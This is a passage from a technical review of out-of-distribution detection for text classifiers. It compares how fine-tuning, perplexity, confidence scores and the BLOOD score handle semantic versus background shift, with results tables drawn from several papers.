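| | RTE | 0.0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| | IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| HuffPost, kept classes | HuffPost, withheld classes | 93.9% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 46.7% |

The pre-trained model makes no errors at this threshold on six of the seven newsgroup pairs. The exception is IMDB, the only OOD set with texts nearly as long as the newsgroup posts. After fine-tuning, the hardest sets are RTE and HuffPost. Both are largely news prose, and several newsgroups discuss subjects that are also in the news. Detection worsens most on the background shift, where the detector goes from accepting almost no SST-2 sentences to accepting most of them.

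On the withheld HuffPost classes, cross-entropy training raises AUROC from 0.550, barely above chance, to 0.877 under Mahalanobis distance, and from 0.816 to 0.925 under KNN distance. These figures come from the paper's main results table, where the rows for cross-entropy and contrastive training on this pair are identical in all eight columns. The cross-entropy row is almost certainly a copying error, because the epoch-by-epoch results in the appendix differ between the two objectives, and the shared row matches contrastive training. The appendix gives cross-entropy AUROCs of 0.887 for Mahalanobis and 0.924 for KNN, and it is the source of the 47.9% FPR95 in the table above. The correction is small and does not change the reversal. Even the fine-tuned detectors accept nearly half of the withheld-class articles.

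The three objectives give similar results on 20 Newsgroups, possibly because each batch held only four texts, which left the contrastive loss few posts of the same class to compare. In a random batch of four from 20 equally common classes, a post shares its class with another post about one time in seven, unless the software adds extra copies of each text. Another contrastive method, from Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), did much better on some dataset pairs, so how much fine-tuning harms far-domain detection depends on the objective. With Mahalanobis distance, its FPR95 was 1.5% on SST-2 and 0.5% on both Multi30K and CLINC150, but 31.2% on RTE and 38.3% on HuffPost.

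The exact size of the harm is uncertain because most of the results come from single runs. Uppaal and colleagues also report three-run averages for SST-2 and RTE, and take their agreement with the main results as a sign of stability. But the averages match the main figures to the last digit in every cell, which three independent fine-tuning runs are very unlikely to produce. A better check is the separate temperature experiment, in which contrastive training, with what appear to be the same settings, had an FPR95 of 34.9% on RTE, compared with 24.8% in the main table. A ten-point difference between runs would be larger than most of the differences between objectives, but smaller than the gap between any objective's FPR95 and zero.

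### When to stop training

The next table shows results over the course of cross-entropy training for three of the pairs. The distance columns give AUROC, then FPR95, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) column gives only AUROC. The pre-trained model has no trained output layer, so it has no meaningful accuracy or MSP.

| ID / OOD data | Epochs | ID accuracy | Mahalanobis | KNN | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
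| 20 Newsgroups / RTE | 0 | – | 1.000 / 0.0% | 1.000 / 0.0% | – |
| | 1 | 79.1% | 0.961 / 22.1% | 0.934 / 33.2% | 0.757 |
| | 10 | 85.8% | 0.945 / 28.5% | 0.922 / 41.0% | 0.833 |
| IMDB / SST-2 | 0 | – | 0.996 / 0.4% | 0.967 / 21.0% | – |
| | 1 | 93.8% | 0.951 / 25.4% | 0.894 / 43.2% | 0.699 |
| | 10 | 93.9% | 0.893 / 61.8% | 0.865 / 74.1% | 0.781 |
| HuffPost / withheld classes | 0 | – | 0.550 / 93.9% | 0.816 / 84.5% | – |
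| | 1 | 74.5% | 0.829 / 62.6% | 0.927 / 48.1% | 0.739 |
| | 10 | 89.0% | 0.887 / 47.9% | 0.924 / 48.9% | 0.844 |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means ending the training before detection deteriorates further. How much accuracy this sacrifices depends on the dataset. On IMDB, the classifier is as accurate after one epoch as after ten, while the share of SST-2 sentences that the detector accepts more than doubles in between. On 20 Newsgroups, most of the deterioration has already happened after the first epoch. Stopping then would keep FPR95 about six points lower, but accuracy would also be nearly seven points lower.

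For the withheld HuffPost classes, the best stopping point depends on the score. KNN distance reaches its highest AUROC, 0.934, after three epochs and then falls slightly, whereas Mahalanobis distance keeps improving for longer. Stopping after one epoch would also lower accuracy by more than 14 points. A developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD text to expect therefore can't choose a stopping point that suits all three pairs.

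MSP improves between the first and tenth epochs on all three pairs, even where both distance-based scores get worse. Fine-tuning therefore harms only the distance-based scores, although MSP performs worse than both throughout.

Linear probing leaves the embeddings, and therefore the detector, unchanged, because it freezes RoBERTa and trains only a classification layer on top. However, a classifier trained this way on 20 Newsgroups reached only about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. A developer with enough computing power can instead run two models, a fine-tuned one to classify and a pre-trained one to detect out-of-distribution text.

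### One cluster per domain, then one per class

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the embeddings are arranged. In a two-dimensional plot of the pre-trained embeddings, newsgroup posts, RTE sentences and SST-2 sentences each form a separate cluster, so they are easy to tell apart by distance. But articles from withheld HuffPost classes lie in the same cluster as the other HuffPost articles, so distance does little to distinguish them. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one cluster per class. Articles from withheld classes then tend to fall outside these clusters, which helps detection, but texts from other datasets are no longer clearly separated and end up between the classes they most resemble.

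Three measurements make this more precise. Let $\theta(u,v)$ be the angle between two vectors, $\mu_c$ the centre of class $c$, and $C$ the number of classes. *Dispersion* is the average angle between class centres:

$$
\text{Disp}=\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\theta(\mu_i,\mu_j)
$$

*Compactness* is the average angle between a text's embedding and the centre of its own class, so a small value means tight classes:

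$$
\text{Comp}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\,\in\,\text{ID}}\ \theta(z_i,\mu_{y_i})
$$

*ID-OOD separability* compares how far OOD and ID texts lie, on average, from their nearest class centre:

$$
\text{Sep}=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{OOD}}\ \min_c\theta(z_x,\mu_c)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{ID}}\ \min_c\theta(z_x,\mu_c)
$$

(Uppaal and colleagues print the formulas with cosine similarities but report the results in degrees. Their statements about which direction is better fit only the angles.) These are the values for cross-entropy training:

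| ID / OOD data | Epochs | Dispersion | Compactness | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups / RTE | 0 | 1.5° | 4.3° | – |
| | 1 | 89.8° | 24.3° | 26.6° |
| | 10 | 92.2° | 14.3° | 29.7° |
| IMDB / SST-2 | 0 | 0.6° | 6.1° | – |
| | 1 | 87.0° | 21.8° | 8.4° |
| | 10 | 130.3° | 14.3° | 15.8° |
| HuffPost / withheld classes | 0 | 3.1° | 9.2° | 0.1° |
| | 1 | 86.4° | 38.3° | 13.3° |
| | 10 | 92.0° | 23.6° | 22.2° |

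Before fine-tuning, the centres of the 20 newsgroup classes are 1.5° apart, while a typical post lies 4.3° from its own centre, so the classes overlap almost completely. Withheld HuffPost articles are on average 0.1° further from the nearest centre than familiar ones, which fits the near-chance AUROC of 0.550. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class centres are almost at right angles. For the newsgroup classes, this is close to the maximum, because 20 directions can be at most about 93° apart on average. The two IMDB classes can move up to 180° apart.

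The effect of $k$ on detection with KNN distance is further evidence that the fine-tuned models form class clusters. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data and RTE as the out-of-distribution data, detection with these models stays strong until $k$ reaches the size of a class, between 400 and 600 posts, and then declines. Beyond that point, even an in-distribution post's $k$-th nearest neighbour is in another class. Detection with the pre-trained model, which has no class clusters, does not decline in this way.

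Separability explains the far-domain results less well. Between the first and tenth epochs it rises from 26.6° to 29.7° for RTE and from 8.4° to 15.8° for SST-2, yet detection gets worse in both cases. Separability is a difference between averages, so it doesn't reflect how much the two groups overlap. Some OOD texts can fall inside a class cluster while some ID texts remain outside all of them, and both raise FPR95. A small gap may be enough for the pre-trained model, because its ID texts all lie within a few degrees of each other.

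The small angles before fine-tuning should also be interpreted carefully, because RoBERTa's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between CLINC150 sentences in the larger version of RoBERTa, an angle of about 2.4°, even though the sentences cover many different subjects. For LLaMA, a much larger language model from Meta, the average was 0.47, or about 62°. An angle of 1.5° between class centres is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a domain cluster. It is stronger evidence that other datasets lie far enough away for the detector to separate them.

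### A wider test with repeated runs

Chen and colleagues compared twelve existing scores on their four background shifts and four sets of new classes before they proposed averaging a pre-trained and a fine-tuned distance. None was best on both kinds of shift. KNN distance in pre-trained RoBERTa had the lowest average FPR95 on background shift, 28.7%, but 63.9% on new classes. After fine-tuning, KNN distance had the lowest average on new classes, 32.8%, but 81.0% on background shift. The best score overall was Mahalanobis distance after training with a contrastive objective that forces a minimum gap between classes. It averaged 51.7% on background shift and 37.6% on new classes.

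Two of Chen and colleagues' dataset pairs resemble those of Uppaal and colleagues, and fine-tuning changed the results in the same direction. With IMDB as ID data and SST-2 as OOD data, fine-tuning raised FPR95 under Mahalanobis distance from 1.5% to 47.8%. On a different split of the HuffPost classes, it lowered FPR95 from 90.1% to 58.2%. Chen and colleagues averaged over five runs, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to one unusual training run.

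To find out what RoBERTa loses during fine-tuning, they tested at several points in its training on SST-2 whether a simple classifier could still tell from its embeddings how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Neither matters for judging a review as positive or negative. Accuracy on both tasks fell as training went on, and so did the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews as OOD. IMDB reviews are far longer than SST-2 sentences, so embeddings that no longer reflect length make the two harder to tell apart.

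Two quantities that fall together need not be cause and effect, so Chen and colleagues tried to preserve the pre-trained features during fine-tuning. If their loss does the harm, protecting them should reduce it. The figures are average FPR95 under Mahalanobis distance:

| Training | Background shift | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
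| An optimiser designed to limit forgetting | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Ten times the learning rate for the output layer | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Linear probing first, then full fine-tuning | 60.3% | 41.6% |

All three methods improved detection of background shift, which supports the explanation, but none detected it nearly as well as the pre-trained model. Linear probing before full fine-tuning helped most, but it was the only method that made new classes harder to detect.

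Part of the pre-trained model's weakness on new classes comes from the choice of embedding. Like Uppaal and colleagues, Chen and colleagues mainly used the vector of RoBERTa's first token. When they instead averaged the vectors of all tokens in the first and last layers, the pre-trained model's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on new classes but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on background shift. Uppaal and colleagues had found almost no difference between using the first token and averaging over all tokens, but they compared the two on the newsgroup pairs, where scores were already close to perfect.

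### Larger models

RoBERTa-base is small by current standards, with about 125 million parameters. Liu, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. For same-domain shift, they took the banking intents of CLINC150, kept half and withheld the rest, and did the same with the travel intents. LLaMA has no summary token, so they used the embedding of the last token in the text. The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, under Mahalanobis distance, averaged over five runs.

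| Model | 20 Newsgroups / other datasets | Banking / withheld intents | Travel / withheld intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no fine-tuning | 0.997 / 0.0% | 0.896 / 56.8% | 0.895 / 68.0% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.995 / 0.3% | 0.958 / 23.1% | 0.980 / 4.5% |
| 65B, no fine-tuning | 1.000 / 0.0% | 0.951 / 25.5% | 0.959 / 18.2% |

Fine-tuning LLaMA still improves detection of withheld classes, but it hardly harms detection of texts from other datasets. The training method seems to matter. Liu, Zhan and colleagues trained LLaMA to write the name of the class after the text, which is close to its original task of predicting the next word. They used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. When they replaced LLaMA's output layer with a classifier and trained on SST-2, distance-based detection got worse, as it had with RoBERTa.

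Size partly makes up for the lack of fine-tuning. The 65-billion-parameter model came close to the fine-tuned 7-billion one on banking requests, but the 30-billion model scored 0.895, no better than the smallest. Without fine-tuning, the larger version of RoBERTa also did worse than the base version on both kinds of shift in tests by Chen and colleagues.

Withheld intents can be very close to familiar ones, as individual errors show. When the ID data were questions about account balances, fine-tuned RoBERTa usually accepted questions such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA rejected most of these but still accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

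Cho, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, got worse results from models without fine-tuning. GPT-2 and two larger models of the same type, up to GPT-J with six billion parameters, all detected OOD texts far less well than a small fine-tuned BERT. But the OOD texts were CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, which they call "far-OOD", and withheld intents from a set of banking questions. Both are still short requests to an assistant, so the result is consistent with pre-trained models being weak within a domain and is not evidence about distant datasets.

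Linear probing was again a poor compromise. With GPT-J frozen and only an output layer trained, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.919 on the out-of-scope requests and 0.891 on the withheld banking intents. Full fine-tuning raised these to 0.984 and 0.937. LoRA did slightly better, with 0.985 and 0.953, although it trained only 1% as many parameters.

More recent work has not overturned the pattern. Shaheen and Mendelson found that, without fine-tuning, withheld classes were much harder to detect than other datasets with Google's Gemma 2. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still relies mainly on the LLaMA experiments for evidence on fine-tuning and OOD detection, and summarises them as showing that large language models are effective detectors without fine-tuning. That holds for distant datasets, but the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model accepted more than half of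 the withheld banking and travel requests as in-distribution.

The LLaMA experiments also leave out background shift, where fine-tuning hurt RoBERTa the most. When SST-2 was the ID data, Liu, Zhan and colleagues excluded IMDB from the OOD sets because both are sentiment datasets. Their results therefore don't show whether a model trained to write class names also keeps its ability to detect a familiar subject in an unfamiliar style.

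## Background shift and semantic shift: classifier confidence against language-model likelihood

The detectors in the fine-tuning experiments mostly measured distances between embeddings. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He compared two other scores: the classifier's confidence in its label and the likelihood that a language model gives the text. On 14 pairs of datasets, confidence was better at detecting new classes and likelihood at detecting new sources, with one exception.

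### Semantic and background features

The distinction between background and semantic features comes from work on bacterial DNA. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a model on DNA from known bacteria to predict each letter from the ones before it. They expected DNA from unknown bacteria to get a lower likelihood, but the AUROC was only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, so an unknown species could get a higher likelihood than a known one just because of its mix of letters. They therefore divided each input into a background part, which follows such overall statistics, and a semantic part, which holds the patterns specific to the training data.

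Arora and colleagues define the two parts by their relation to the label $y$. The semantic features $\phi_s(x)$ of a text vary with the label, and the background features $\phi_b(x)$ do not:

$$
p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\neq p(\phi_s(x)),\qquad p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)=p(\phi_b(x))
$$

For a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, "wonderful" is a semantic feature and "screenplay" is a background feature. In a restaurant review, "waiter" may replace "screenplay", but "wonderful" still means praise.

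If the two parts are also independent of each other, the probability of a text is a product:

$$
p(x)=p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))
$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label:

$$
p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))}=\frac{p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(\phi_s(x))}=p(y\mid\phi_s(x))
$$

The background terms cancel because $p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)$ equals $p(\phi_b(x))$. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these label probabilities, so a change in the background alone cannot affect it. A density estimate, by contrast, keeps both terms:

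$$
\log p(x)=\log p(\phi_s(x))+\log p(\phi_b(x))
$$

According to this argument, a more accurate estimate of the label probabilities should not help with background shift. Chen and colleagues found results consistent with this. When they combined the confidence of five RoBERTa classifiers instead of using one, average FPR95 fell from 56.9% to 48.8% on new classes, but only from 88.9% to 88.4% on background shift.

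However, the derivation describes an ideal classifier. A real one learns from a limited sample and may pick up background features that happen to correlate with a label. The cancellation also requires that the background doesn't change what the semantic features mean. For example, "sick" is praise in some posts about music and a complaint in a restaurant review, so the source of the text helps determine the label.

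### Two hundred dimensions

Arora and colleagues checked the argument on artificial data, using 200-dimensional points drawn from Gaussian distributions so that they could shift the semantic and background coordinates separately. They set the size of the semantic shift by an overlap rate $r$ between the ID and OOD data. A larger $r$ means a weaker shift, because more overlap leaves the OOD data closer to the ID data. The paper's discussion of the results treats $r$ this way, although the paper also mistakenly describes a larger $r$ as a stronger shift. Confidence was the better detector for large semantic shifts, and density was better for large background shifts.

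A simplified case with 200 independent coordinates shows how big the difference can be. Suppose every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. Two equally common classes differ only in the first coordinate, where one has a mean of 3 and the other a mean of −3. The remaining 199 coordinates are background and have a mean of 0. Even if both detectors know these distributions exactly, their AUROCs are approximately as follows:

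| OOD data | Confidence | Density |
|---|---|---|
| New class with a mean of 0 in the first coordinate | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| New class with a mean of 6 in the first coordinate | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Same two classes, each background coordinate moved by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the new class lies between the two familiar ones, so the classifier's confidence is low. The density depends on the squared distance from a class centre, summed over all 200 coordinates. The new class raises this sum by about 4 on average, but the sum varies between ID points with a standard deviation of 20, so variation in the 199 background coordinates hides the change in the one that matters. In the third row, small background changes raise the sum by about 50, which is enough to detect from the density but has no effect on confidence.

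The second row is a semantic shift that confidence gets almost entirely wrong. The new class lies beyond one of the familiar classes, on the side away from the other, so the classifier is more confident about it than about its own training data. Confidence depends on semantic features but doesn't necessarily fall when they change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main objection to confidence scores. A classifier that has learned only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog has whatever features distinguish trucks from cars.

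They also object to density scores, because a detector needs the ratio of a text's probability under the OOD distribution to its probability under the ID distribution, and a density estimate gives only the ID probability. A more accurate model of the ID data can therefore be a worse detector. In their one-dimensional example, ID points come from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD points from one centred on 2. Scoring points by the correct ID density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because points at −2 and 2 get the same score. A badly wrong model, with its centre moved far to the left, gives about 0.92, because it ranks points from left to right.

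### Where the split fits the three kinds of shift

Same-domain shift most closely matches semantic shift, and near-domain shift is often background shift. Far-domain shift usually combines the two, in proportions that depend on the ID data. When Chen and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups as ID data and text from other tasks as OOD data, the pre-trained Mahalanobis distance accepted only 0.01% of the OOD texts, which suggests that differences in background made them easy to detect. With film-review sentences from SST-2 as ID data, it accepted 35.8%.

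The match is loose because the classifier's task determines which features are semantic. Topic is semantic for a news classifier but background for a sentiment classifier. Moving from film reviews to restaurant reviews therefore counts as a background shift as long as the labels are "positive" and "negative", though a tester who goes by the subject alone might well call it far-domain.

Withholding classes doesn't isolate semantic features either. For one of their tests of semantic shift, Arora and colleagues kept the five largest classes of the HuffPost dataset as ID data and treated the rest as OOD. *News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022) lists the five largest as "Politics", "Wellness", "Entertainment", "Travel" and "Style & Beauty". "Healthy Living" is the seventh largest, so it counts as OOD, although many of its articles would presumably fit under "Wellness". A detector that accepts those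 articles as ID is penalized because of how editors categorized them.

The classes also differ in background. Misra found that abstract length varies between classes, and that HuffPost's coverage shifted from wellness, parenting and beauty in 2013 towards politics, world news and entertainment in 2017. So length and date are related to the label, which breaks the assumption behind the derivation. A language model could detect some withheld articles by their length or the events they mention.

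### Perplexity as a detector

To estimate the density of a text, Arora and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. They fine-tuned it on the ID texts, which takes no labels, and scored new texts by perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$
\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)
$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.83, the inverse of their geometric mean. Less predictable texts therefore have higher perplexities. The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign and would give the reciprocal, 0.35. This score is misnamed, but it works with the paper's decision rule, which flags texts with *low* scores, because the reciprocal is low for improbable texts. Chen and colleagues avoid the confusion by defining their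 score as $1/\text{PPL}(x)$.

Perplexity gives every token equal weight, whether or not it bears on the label. In an article from a withheld news class, function words, sentence patterns and many of the names may be as predictable as in any other HuffPost article, so the few words that reveal the topic may have little effect on the average.

Fine-tuning affects which texts a language model assigns low probability. Without fine-tuning, perplexity mostly reflects how common a text's wording is in the model's original training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this with OLMo, a family of language models with public training data, and found that a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occurred in that data. Perplexity is still used with larger models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) includes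 it among its measures of how far users' prompts have moved from an earlier distribution.

### Fourteen pairs of datasets

Twelve of the 14 pairs test background shift. Six come from three sets of reviews with sentiment labels (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp), each used as ID data against the other two. Another six are formed the same way from three datasets for natural language inference (SNLI, MNLI and RTE), in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The last two pairs test semantic shift. One is the HuffPost split, and the other withholds classes from DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries.

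On the HuffPost split, MSP had an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.602 for perplexity. The order reversed with SST-2 as ID data and IMDB as OOD data, where MSP had an AUROC of 0.662, compared with 0.979 for perplexity. The derivation predicts the reversal but not the 0.662, since an ideal classifier's confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5 on a pure background shift. Either RoBERTa's confidence depends on background features, or the long IMDB reviews also express sentiment differently from the single sentences in SST-2.

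The exception was MNLI against RTE, a background shift on which perplexity did not beat MSP. A likely reason is that MNLI covers many genres, so a language model fine-tuned on it may not assign unusually low likelihoods to RTE's news and encyclopedia sentences. Confidence is also unreliable on inference data. When Li and colleagues tested BART, another pre-trained language model, after training on MNLI, every confidence-based score they tried had an FPR95 above 95% on SNLI, about what random scores would give.

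Chen and colleagues also ran MSP and perplexity on their eight pairs. Average AUROCs showed the same reversal. MSP scored 0.655 on background shift and 0.778 on new classes, and perplexity scored 0.743 and 0.610. The FPR95 figures for the individual pairs are less tidy:

| Shift | ID data | OOD data | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 90.5% | 64.7% |
| | IMDB | SST-2 | 79.2% | 7.3% |
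| | Twitter posts | Wikipedia comments | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| | Wikipedia comments | Twitter posts | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| New classes | HuffPost | withheld classes | 72.2% | 93.5% |
| | AG News | withheld classes | 85.1% | 95.8% |
| | ROSTD (assistant requests) | withheld classes | 51.2% | 87.0% |
| | CLINC150 | withheld classes | 19.1% | 97.4% |

Perplexity's advantage on background shift comes entirely from the two pairs of film-review datasets. On the two toxicity-detection pairs, neither score is useful in practice at this threshold, though MSP does slightly better. MSP consistently outperforms perplexity on new classes. The gap is largest on CLINC150, where perplexity accepts a larger share of the withheld requests than of the familiar ones.

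The result for SST-2 against IMDB also conflicts with the earlier one. If a detector accepts a share $F$ of OOD texts when it accepts 95% of ID texts, its AUROC can be at most $1-0.05F$. With $F=0.647$, the maximum is 0.968, below the 0.979 that Arora and colleagues report for perplexity. The two groups must have prepared the texts or trained GPT-2 differently. The direction of the result is the same in both, but the near-perfect AUROC depends on details of the set-up.

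On each kind of shift, the best embedding distance that Chen and colleagues tested beat both MSP and perplexity. The reversal between these two scores is therefore more useful for understanding what they measure than for choosing a detector.

### An oracle that is no upper bound

For comparison, Arora and colleagues trained an "oracle" classifier on labelled examples of both ID and OOD text, which a real detector never gets. The oracle is a logistic regression on a bag of words, so it uses only which words a text contains and ignores their order.

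Despite its name, the oracle does not set an upper limit on detector performance. On the HuffPost split, it had an AUROC of 0.720, below the 0.789 of MSP, which had no OOD articles to learn from. The oracle did have OOD articles, but its bag-of-words representation is crude. It has to learn what each word indicates from its training examples, and headlines and abstracts are so short that many informative words appear only a few times. RoBERTa has already learned from pre-training that "senator" and "congresswoman" are related. The OOD side also combines more than 30 classes with no vocabulary in common, so few words indicate "any other topic". A low oracle score therefore doesn't show that two datasets are hard to separate, although a high score does show that vocabulary alone separates them.

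Li and colleagues built a stronger oracle for images, a linear classifier trained on the same internal features that the distance-based detectors use. Its errors are at least partly due to those features. Even with the largest model they tested, its AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of new classes. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. This is a slight overstatement, because a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot.

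### Challenge sets and repeated words

Arora and colleagues also tested challenge sets, whose examples expose classifiers that rely on shortcuts. MSP performed close to chance on most of these sets. A classifier that relies on a shortcut is confident whether or not its answer is right, so its confidence can't be used to detect its errors.

Perplexity had its worst result on Antonym, a set of natural language inference pairs in which the second sentence repeats the first with one word replaced by its opposite. AUROC was 0.045, which means that an Antonym pair had lower perplexity than a pair from the ID data in more than 95% of comparisons.

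Antonym pairs have low perplexity because the second sentence repeats most of the first. Suppose the first sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50. In an ordinary pair, the ten tokens of the second sentence might each have a probability of 1 in 20, which gives the pair a perplexity of about 32. In an Antonym pair, GPT-2 can predict nine of those tokens from the first sentence, perhaps with a probability of 0.9 each. Even if the antonym itself has a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the pair's perplexity falls to about 10, because the nine repeated tokens lower it more than the antonym raises it.

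A detector that flagged unusually low perplexity would catch these pairs but miss the IMDB reviews, whose perplexity is unusually high. Flagging both extremes would catch both, but would also cause more false alarms on ordinary text.

### Smoothness between layers

Perplexity requires a second model and the ID texts to train it on. A developer who downloads a finished classifier may have neither. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, propose a score called BLOOD that needs only the classifier's weights. It measures how strongly a tiny change in a text's vector at one layer alters the vector at the next. If $h_l$ is the vector at layer $l$ and $f_{l+1}$ is the function that turns it into the next one, the score is the sum of all the squared derivatives:

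$$
\phi_l(x)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial (f_{l+1})_i}{\partial (h_l)_j}\right)^2
$$

A large value means the transformation is abrupt, which suggests that the text is OOD. There are almost 590,000 derivatives between two vectors of 768 numbers, so Jelenić and colleagues estimate the sum from 50 pairs of random vectors. They prefer a version that uses only the last step, where fine-tuning changes the model most.

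The idea is that fine-tuning smooths the transformations for texts like the training data and leaves those for other texts mostly unchanged. Comparing embeddings before and after training showed that, on the simpler tasks, the embeddings of ID texts had usually moved further than those of OOD texts. On harder tasks, RoBERTa's embeddings of OOD texts moved about as much or more, and the transformations for these texts became more abrupt, which also helps detection.

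For semantic shift, they trained on the even-numbered classes of 20 Newsgroups and withheld the odd-numbered ones. For background shift, they trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp reviews. They used RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a model of similar size with a different pre-training task. The figures are AUROCs averaged over five runs:

| Model | Shift | BLOOD | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | semantic | 0.616 | 0.695 | 0.720 |
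| | background | 0.627 | 0.543 | 0.594 |
| ELECTRA | semantic | 0.625 | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| | background | 0.594 | 0.430 | 0.393 |

BLOOD is the best of the three on background shift and the worst on semantic shift. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BLOOD depends on how the model encodes a text, whereas most other scores depend on the model's prediction. But BLOOD's score of 0.627 is weak, and its lead over Mahalanobis distance in RoBERTa is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs is almost 0.06. The study did not test perplexity, which had done far better on the similar shift from SST-2 to IMDB.

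The number of classes also affects the ranking. Reducing a set of patent summaries from nine classes to two, with general news sentences as OOD text, lowered RoBERTa's AUROC with BLOOD from 0.895 to 0.797 but raised it with MSP from 0.702 to 0.897. With only two classes, fewer patents are hard to classify, so low confidence becomes a better sign of OOD text. BLOOD does worse because the easier task no longer makes the transformations of OOD texts more abrupt.

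With ELECTRA, MSP scored 0.430 on background shift, which is below chance, so the classifier was usually more confident about Yelp reviews than about the SST-2 sentences it was trained to classify. It was also more often right about the Yelp reviews, with an F1 score of 95.1% compared with 88.6% on SST-2. Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion. Confidence was therefore still higher where the classifier performed better, but it failed to detect that the reviews came from an unfamiliar source.

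### Whether to flag text that the classifier gets right

Arora and colleagues' SST-2 classifier also gained 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on Yelp. Most of the debate over flagging such inputs concerns images, where background shift is usually called "covariate shift".

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) holds that treating familiar classes in a new style as OOD contradicts the purpose of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most researchers try to detect new classes, but it also defines OOD inputs more broadly as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Li and colleagues warn that training a model to detect new classes can conflict with training it to generalise. They trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a sample of outside images,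 which made it better at detecting most new classes but reduced its accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%.

On the other side, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should flag covariate shift because it can remove information a model needs without reducing the model's confidence. A text equivalent might be a review that lost every "not" in a faulty transcription. Chen and colleagues argue for flagging background shift because accuracy tends to drop significantly and wrong predictions have serious consequences in safety-critical settings. However, the Yelp results show that accuracy does not always drop.

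Arora and colleagues defend abstaining where errors have serious consequences. On Yelp, the classifier is 94.4% accurate, so it gets 56 of every 1,000 reviews wrong. Flagging all 1,000 for a person to read is worthwhile only if preventing one error justifies reading about 18 reviews. If it does, there is even more reason to have a person read the SST-2 sentences, since the classifier gets 62 of every 1,000 wrong.

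High costs alone therefore can't justify flagging Yelp reviews while letting film reviews through. The stronger reason is that an operator normally has no labels for text from a new source, and so can't know whether accuracy has risen by half a point or fallen by thirty. Once someone has labelled a few hundred examples and found that accuracy holds, that reason no longer applies, and continuing to flag the source only creates work.

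*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a third position, proposed by Averly and Chao, in which each text is judged by whether the model classifies it correctly. Under that rule, 944 of every 1,000 Yelp reviews would count as acceptable. A detector that flagged them all would score badly, although the same behaviour earns it a near-perfect AUROC when texts are judged only by their source. The rule also makes OOD status specific to each model, so retraining the classifier could change which texts in a test set count as OOD.

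## Eight add-on detectors tested on near, far and foreign-language text

A developer with a finished classifier may want a detector that needs no retraining and no examples of OOD text. Baran and colleagues compared eight such detectors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa five times on each of seven ID datasets, using different random seeds, and ran all eight detectors on the resulting 35 classifiers. KNN distance was the most reliable, but it still accepted as ID about three quarters of the headlines from withheld news classes.

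### Five more scores

Three of the eight are maximum softmax probability (MSP), the energy score and KNN distance. The other five, like most of the eight, come from research on images:

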